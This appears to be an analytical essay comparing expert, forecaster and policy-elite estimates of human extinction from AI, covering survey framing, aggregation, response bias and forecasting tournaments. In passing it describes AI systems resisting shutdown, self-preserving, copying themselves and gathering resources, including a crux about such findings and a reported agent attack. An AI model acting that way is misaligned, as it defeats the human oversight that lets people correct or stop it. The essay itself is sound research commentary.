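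Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. Some researchers named the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Of the 2,778 respondents, 196 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because the chance that a machine has been invented can't be lower by a later date. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such large framing effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

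### Two percent or one in 30 million?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. These figures are close to those of the tournament's specialists.

The institute then asked people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of

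0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

The new format changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from using odds and how much from the examples. The lower figure may not be closer to what people believe. Taken literally, it means the typical graduate thought human extinction this century was less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president. Most of them had probably never put a number on extinction before and let the questionnaire guide their answers. Their estimates of the risk from AI relative to the risk from all causes changed much less. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first format and half of it in the second.

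It is uncertain how strongly the format affects experts. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it was probably smaller in the tournament, since most specialists already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If switching to odds lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their median of 5 percent would become about 1 in 12,000.

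Grace and colleagues offer some evidence that this would not happen. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines gave a median of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought about them little. If the format alone produced high answers, one might expect careful thought to lower them. But people may also think more about a danger because it already worries them. A better test would randomly assign researchers and officials to the two formats. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's plans. XPT stands for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

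Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 has to type 0.01, but may enter 0 or 1 instead, and 1 is a hundred times too high. Some people also write "50" to mean they have no idea. If a tenth of a group does this and the others average 5 percent, the group's mean rises to 9.5 percent.

Ranges have a different problem, because they suggest what a normal answer would be. If the options are below 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, and above 20 percent, a respondent without a firm view may choose the middle one. If the options ran from "below one in a billion" to "above 1 percent", the same person might choose something far lower. Ranges also hide differences among very low estimates, as they did for the national security practitioners who put the risk of extinction below 1 percent.

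Published estimates can also influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future forecasters may start from the tournament's medians and adjust them slightly. Estimates would then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

### Combining answers that differ by a factor of hundreds

Suppose that five experts put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 90 percent. Their mean is 21.2 percent and their median is 5 percent. A third summary, which some forecasters prefer, is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the five answers become about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 9. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

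(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.056.

Converting these odds back gives a probability of 0.056/1.056, or about 5.3 percent.

The median describes the typical expert. The mean is useful to someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct figure and that each is equally likely to be the one. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 21.2 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold increase in odds the same weight as a tenfold decrease, which makes sense if each expert has separate evidence and the aim is to combine it into one forecast.

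The mean and the geometric mean of odds are sensitive to opposite extremes. If the lowest answer falls from 0.1 percent to one in a million, the mean stays at 21.2 percent, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.4 percent. If anyone answers zero, it drops to zero. The mean depends far more on the highest answer, since the 90 percent answer contributes 18 of its 21.2 percentage points. Some people consider extinction from AI almost impossible and others almost certain, so the choice of summary can matter more than the differences between professions.

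### Who answers and who declines?

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will build machines that outperform people at everything, which not every researcher expects, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their figures. He would rather fund research to assess each risk and benefit.

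Dietterich is right that an estimate based on an assumption should be quoted with that assumption. But in this survey, the question with the assumption produced the lowest mean, and the three direct questions didn't include it. His doubt about whether respondents had analyzed the risk is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Naming a cause might not have lowered the estimates, since the one question that did so got the highest answers.

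Dietterich's refusal also shows why a vague invitation can't fully prevent bias. It stops people from staying away because of the subject, but they can still leave when they see the questions. If sceptics are more likely to leave, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. Very worried researchers might also stay away, for example because they think surveys are a waste of time, but the questions seem more likely to put off sceptics.

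Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. AI Impacts' checks partly support her. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as invitees overall. The figure was 61 percent for people working in industry, 66 percent for women and 84 percent for people in Asia.

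These imbalances probably had little effect on the risk estimates. Seniority made little difference to researchers' answers, and the median was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample.

Bias from strong opinions is harder to rule out, but people preoccupied with AI's future can't have produced the median on their own. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. On the question about the five outcomes, 57.8 percent gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 percent chance. Even if everyone who had thought a great deal about the subject was in that group, removing them would leave

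(57.8 − 10.3)/(100 − 10.3) ≈ 53 percent,

which is still a majority. AI Impacts also tried to limit bias by raising the response rate. It offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and extended the offer to everyone after the paid group responded at a much higher rate.

The mean is less secure. If the 85 percent who didn't respond would have given answers half as high on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9 percent instead of 16. Critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from organizations associated with effective altruism, which might have influenced its choice of questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

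Among AI safety specialists, career choice almost certainly pushes the estimates upward. If 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 50 percent and the other 900 put it at 2 percent, the mean is 6.8 percent. If a fifth of the worried researchers and a fiftieth of the others then go into AI safety, the new field has 20 worried members and 18 others. Its mean is about 27 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Real specialists also learn from their work, so some of their extra concern may reflect better knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment within the community. They think a milder version of the same bias affects AI researchers in general, since many enter the field because they believe AI can change the world.

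The Institute for Security and Technology recruited policy professionals through personal networks, which probably also favored people who are concerned about AI. If this raised the estimates, it could help explain the high median for AI operating outside human control, but not why most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. The share giving such low estimates would then be even larger in the wider national security community.

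The survey's timing may have lowered that figure, because respondents answered before news of the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them said they had needed to update their predictions in recent months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arguments about p(doom) reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic over researchers' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay that year, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI to justify policies that restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government owes its citizens an explanation and a number alone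 isn't one. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count outcomes in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligence or be able to control it.

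Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a model of how the world works. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The danger from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable model. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but each of those probabilities is itself a judgment.

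Without similar cases or a model, a forecaster can only appeal to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this doesn't work for rare events. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The only difference is that one never answers below 1 percent. For a one-in-a-million event, this forecaster's answer is 10,000 times too high. But such events make up a tiny share of the questions and almost never happen, so the error hardly affects the score. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

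Some scoring rules give an uncertain forecaster a reason to choose the higher end of a range. The logarithmic score, for example, imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for assigning 1 percent to something that never happens. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if most of the forecasters share the same bias.

Forecasting specialists accept much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a partial remedy, described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. As the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve, the institute will examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight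 years hold different views on long-term existential risks. Even a clear difference would not show who is right about extinction, but it would be better than having no track record.

The case against using probabilities is weaker on what officials should do instead. A minister deciding whether to require safety tests can't wait for a reference class. Either decision implies a judgment about whether the danger is large enough to justify the cost of the tests, and that judgment is harder for others to challenge if the minister refuses to state a number.

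Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of existential risk, but they make similar judgments themselves. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that people who consider the risk impossible to estimate can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. Their objection implies that a techno-optimist's estimate should be no higher than about 0.015 percent.

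They answer that whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof. This is reasonable for a burdensome ban, but less so for an easy precaution, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high.

A range of estimates can help with such decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that a testing requirement would cost $10 billion and reduce the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. If that probability is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × $10 trillion, so the tests pay for themselves if *p* is above 0.1 percent. A pause that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would pay for itself only if *p* were above 10 percent. An official who can only say that the risk is somewhere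 between 0.5 and 5 percent should therefore support the tests and oppose the pause. If the range were 0.01 to 20 percent, the official could not use it to decide on either policy.

This calculation works only if the loss has a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent every future life. Any probability above zero could then justify almost any sacrifice, and the estimate would no longer matter. The calculation also depends on how much a policy would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. Another reader of the essay noted that it is often unclear whether such estimates already assume that companies and governments will take precautions. Someone might give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, and a legislator could then cite that figure as a reason not to regulate. The Delphi study came closer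 to what officials need, because its experts estimated each risk both under business as usual and with practical safeguards in place.

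## Why do professions disagree about the risk?

The best-supported explanation is a difference in general outlook. Some people expect the world to change slowly and societies to cope with danger, while others expect advanced AI to transform the world quickly, and debate has done little to bring their views closer. Professional duties, sources of information, financial interests and ignorance of the arguments may also contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. Very little of the evidence for any of these explanations comes from policymakers.

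Experts may disagree more within professions than between them. The four professions on the LEAP panel made largely similar forecasts about AI progress. Some AI researchers put the risk close to zero, while about a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. That spread is much wider than the gap between the typical researcher and the typical national security practitioner. A good explanation should therefore also account for disagreement within a single profession.

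### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field emailed his 2025 survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent replied. They rated how well they knew several concepts, then rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two overlapping clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch off any that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and gain control. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally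 overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates this idea. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew it a little, and the remaining 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

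The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence. Among respondents who knew that concept, 29 percent thought future AI systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. The correlation between knowing the concept and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in those answers.

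Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. The two could also have a common cause. For example, a student whose friends work on AI safety will probably learn the terms they use and come to share their fears.

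The mix of respondents could also create the correlation. Suppose 20 of 100 academics and engineers know the concept. Half of those who know it are worried, and so are half of the 80 who don't, which means knowing the concept makes no difference in this group. If ten safety researchers join the sample, and all of them know the concept and are worried, then 20 of the 30 people who know it are worried, or 67 percent, compared with 50 percent of those who don't.

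Field's sample included a small group like this. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study. They gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

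Respondents may also have considered an idea without knowing its name. Most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Academics (3.35) and safety researchers (3.71) rated this statement fairly similarly. They differed far more on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, which academics rated 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

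Field ran an experiment to test whether learning about the risk makes people more concerned. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

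The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text. With groups this size, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and one point is more than half the distance between academics and safety researchers. Measuring how much each person's answer changed, as Field did, is somewhat more sensitive, but few people change their view of humanity's future after reading an excerpt for five minutes.

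Longer exposure may have more effect on beginners, who changed their minds the most after Nate Soares' talk at Harvard. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the low extinction estimates in the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that most of those practitioners were familiar with advanced AI concepts and used AI tools several times a week. But someone can know AI well without knowing the arguments about misaligned goals, as Field's academics show.

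### AI experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a better test of whether people change their minds when they hear the arguments. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, and paid them for persuasive reasoning as well as accurate forecasts. Months of discussion did not close the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then at 12 percent. The median superforecaster put these chances at 0.38 and 2.13 percent.

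Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement is not specific to AI, although the gap was widest there. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, and its research director notes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. Karger suggests that these estimates may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. The two groups also had different social ties. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

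Some readers objected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

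For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view. Sceptics could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

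The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count. One participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to expect this kind of takeover instead.

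| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments were not the main reason for the lower estimates. About as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

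Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against the theory that the two sides simply misunderstand each other, since both could summarize the opposing case well. I would expect less resistance from people new to the subject, because anyone easily persuaded by the arguments for AI risk during the tournament would no longer have given an estimate below 1 percent and so would not have qualified as a sceptic.

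The groups also disagree about disasters that some people would survive. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The ratio between the groups fell from more than 160 for extinction to 32, which suggests that some sceptics think AI could kill billions of people but not everyone.

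### Which cruxes remained?

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

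The effect is so small partly because the sceptics saw only about a 1 percent chance of such a finding. If it came, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to about 1 percent. Their present estimate should already be the average of what they would believe in either case. If *x* is their estimate without the finding, then

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

which makes *x* about 0.09 percent. The outcome they considered 99 percent likely would therefore hardly change their minds.

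The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI could apparently still stop the agents. But sceptics had said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory, so asking the same 22 people again would be useful.

The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research and about whether major powers would go to war, which might speed up investment in AI. Near-term economic effects mattered surprisingly little to either group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have noticed something new, but a group can also keep a mistaken view because its members are all waiting for each other to change their minds first.

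Both sides expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

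The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. If the risk were the same every year, the sceptics' figure would amount to about 2.7 percent by 2100. Their estimate for existential catastrophe by then was far lower, because it excluded the milder outcomes and because many of them expected the danger to come later.

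The two groups based their forecasts on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and reasoned that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous for those already there. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

This last difference may not reflect a general habit of mind. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can say that nothing like it has ever happened. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that this one is too. Because the study covered only AI, it can't settle whether the concerned participants trust long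 arguments in general. To find out, researchers would have to watch them debate something else.

### Who foresaw AI progress better?

AI experts did. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
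| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. They had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

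The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the experts are not necessarily right about extinction as well. The experts did worse on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is rapid.

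The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. These results are a good reason to discount superforecasters' doubts about the speed of AI progress, but they are weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

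Superforecasters also think a serious AI disaster is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median estimate of 70 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a disaster could escalate to human extinction.

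The national security practitioners' answers follow a similar pattern, with a high estimate for AI operating outside human control and a very low one for extinction. They may share the superforecasters' belief that humanity usually gets through crises. This is a guess, because IST did not ask about their outlook, and people who plan for wars could just as easily be pessimists.

### Do officials see what their job is to see?

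A general has to prepare for attacks by other countries, and failing to do so can end a career. Few officials have the job of preventing human extinction. Security professionals may naturally think first of enemies using AI and only later of AI acting on its own. Consistent with this, 72 percent of IST's respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats.

But people outside the security world give similar answers. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came from many fields, and they also placed weapons and cyberattacks, along with false information, among the five most severe risks. Malicious use was the most common worry among the researchers surveyed by University College London. IST also asked specifically about threats to US national security, which would lead almost anyone to think of adversaries. The IST ranking is therefore weak evidence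 that a security career changes what people believe about AI.

People's careers may instead influence which version of a danger they think of. The Delphi experts rated dangerous AI capabilities and reckless competition between developers as the most severe risks. When IST asked about military uses of AI, respondents were most concerned that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, and 62 percent put this in their top three. This is a form of losing control that a military officer can picture happening in a command center.

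Professional duties can also lead people to favor different policies even when their estimates are the same. Suppose two officials both see a 1 percent chance of a disaster from misaligned AI. One is responsible for product safety and wants to slow down. The other is responsible for deterring China and opposes a delay, believing it would raise the chance of losing a war by 2 percentage points.

The Pentagon made this kind of comparison in its AI strategy of January 2026, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence doesn't indicate how large the department thinks either risk is. Slightly more of IST's respondents favored safety over speed than the reverse, so they did not simply adopt the Pentagon's position.

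IST could test the effect of professional duties more directly by comparing respondents from different departments. Roughly 45 had worked in the Defense Department and 35 in the State Department, though some had worked in both. If former diplomats and former defense officials gave the same estimates, that would be evidence against the idea that their duties shape their estimates.

### Where do officials get their information?

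In written answers, IST's respondents described senior officials without technical expertise, agencies that depend on vendors for information, and a government that can't independently test the systems it buys. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another warned that companies could use the government's dependence on them to shape policy for profit.

This is the most direct evidence about policy elites for any of the explanations, but it has limits. The respondents were mostly describing their colleagues, and specialists often feel that others neglect their subject. IST used AI models to help find common themes in the answers, and its staff then checked those themes against the full text. IST reports "near-universal agreement" that the security community underestimates the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't give a count.

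It is also unclear whether poor information makes officials worry too little or too much. Respondents thought their community overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others. If an agency relies on one company for everything it knows about a new model, its officials have no way to check what they are told. They may see no danger if the company's salespeople call the model safe and reliable, or become alarmed if its researchers warn that the next model could escape human control.

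Outside groups offer to fill this gap. By 2023, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that received money from Open Philanthropy, was placing fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. In Britain, ControlAI briefs parliamentarians for free. These programs give busy officials access to people who understand the technology and don't work for the companies selling it. They also give funders with strong views about existential risk some influence over who explains AI to the government.

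The evidence doesn't establish whether these programs work, although critics and defenders both tend to assume that they do. An office that hosts a fellow or accepts a briefing may already have been interested in AI risk, so comparing it with other offices has the same weakness as Field's correlation. ControlAI's list of supporters shows that its staff can get meetings and signatures, but nobody recorded officials' estimates before the briefings, so we can't tell how the briefings changed them. An adviser could also lower an official's estimate by explaining why some frightening scenario is unlikely.

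An organization with more requests for briefings than it can handle could run a fair and fairly inexpensive test by choosing at random whom to brief first, then asking everyone the same questions a month later. If it also varied the speaker between an AI safety specialist, a sceptical academic and a company employee, the results would show how much the choice of adviser affects people's answers.

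### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organization that scrutinizes automated decision-making, argues that AI companies benefit from warnings of existential risk. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm they caused, while AI companies draw attention to enormous harm in the future. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the companies themselves can handle such a dangerous technology.

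Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and inconsistency. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the statement on extinction that the heads of leading AI companies had signed. She then praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. Later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act. Earlier policy documents from Washington and Brussels had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

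These events fit Kayser-Bril's account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed many people at once and competing companies were unwilling to stop alone. He infers the executives' motives from what they did and has no document or witness to confirm them. Even if he is right about the motives, the warnings could still be true.

Researchers' estimates of the risk hardly changed between AI Impacts' 2022 survey and its October 2023 survey, which came several months after the statement on extinction. If the companies' campaign had created the fear of extinction, the estimates should have risen. The 2022 sample was too small to rule out a modest rise, but the concern clearly existed before the campaign. Bostrom had described the danger two decades earlier, when there was hardly an AI industry to benefit.

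Kayser-Bril's argument works better as an account of what politicians talked about. Von der Leyen adopted the companies' wording, and a speech can shift an administration's attention without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, however, warnings of catastrophe did not make ordinary readers less concerned about immediate harms.

Alarm about AI can also hurt AI companies' business. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. If a company persuades officials that its products are dangerous, they may impose restrictions instead of relying on voluntary rules.

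Conversely, people accuse critics of regulation of playing down the risk because rules would cost them money. This motive is plausible too. Jensen Huang, who opposed a slowdown in September 2026, sells chips to AI companies. Yann LeCun worked for Facebook when he argued that AI would have no urge to dominate, and no leader from Meta, its parent company, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The AI industry has also spent heavily on American elections.

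Like Kayser-Bril's evidence, this establishes a motive without showing that the motive produced the belief. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work at a university, are also sceptical of restrictions. AI Impacts found the same median estimate in industry as in academia. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to tell Field that catastrophic risks are overstated, but they disagreed more strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. If commercial interests strongly shaped beliefs, one would expect larger differences, at least at the few companies with the most at stake. The surveys include too few of those companies' employees to show whether their beliefs differ.

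AI safety specialists have interests of their own. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if these specialists are right about the risk, they are among the most important people in history, so they would find it hard to conclude that the danger is small. Superforecasters, by contrast, could raise their estimates to 2 or 3 percent without giving up much. Questioning motives can discredit almost anyone in this debate, so tracking whether people's estimates change when they change jobs would be more informative.

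### Which explanations apply to policy elites?

Policy professionals report that their institutions lack expertise and depend on vendors. This is direct evidence on two of the explanations, but nobody has measured how it affects estimates of the risk. Their ranking of threats and the Pentagon's strategy show what security institutions prioritize, which is at best indirect evidence that professional duties influence beliefs about extinction.

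The other explanations come from studies of different people. Field surveyed AI experts, and the tournament and the adversarial collaboration compared specialists with superforecasters. The argument about incentives relies on the public conduct of companies and politicians. Officials might be more open to new arguments than superforecasters because many have never had to defend an estimate, or less open because they have institutions to defend. An adversarial collaboration between security officials and AI researchers would be the most direct way to find out.

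## Why do governments and policy elites differ between regions?

Nobody has measured whether officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and Nairobi would give different probabilities for human extinction from AI. The large international surveys of elites measure how AI ranks against other worries, such as recession and war, but not how likely respondents think it is to end humanity. Governments clearly differ in what they say and do about AI. Rivalry and regulatory tradition explain much of this difference, but they could lead governments to different policies even if their officials all gave the same estimate of the risk.

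### Surveys that cover many countries

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on 1,302 responses from its network of people in business, universities, government and other fields. In August and September 2025, respondents scored 33 risks from 1 to 7 by likely severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years, with an average score of 3.50, and fifth for the next ten years, with an average of 5.28, the largest rise in rank of any risk.

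These scores can't be converted into probabilities of extinction, because the definition of the AI risk covers any negative consequences for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The report calls loss of control to AI "the ultimate threat to societies" and cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this is the writers' view, and the survey did not ask respondents about it.

The closest question was about the general outlook for all technology, not only AI. The possible answers ranged from "negligible risk of global catastrophes" to catastrophic risks "looming". According to the World Economic Forum, only 18 percent chose one of the two most optimistic answers for the next ten years. The others expected at least a "moderate" risk of global catastrophes, but the survey did not define "moderate".

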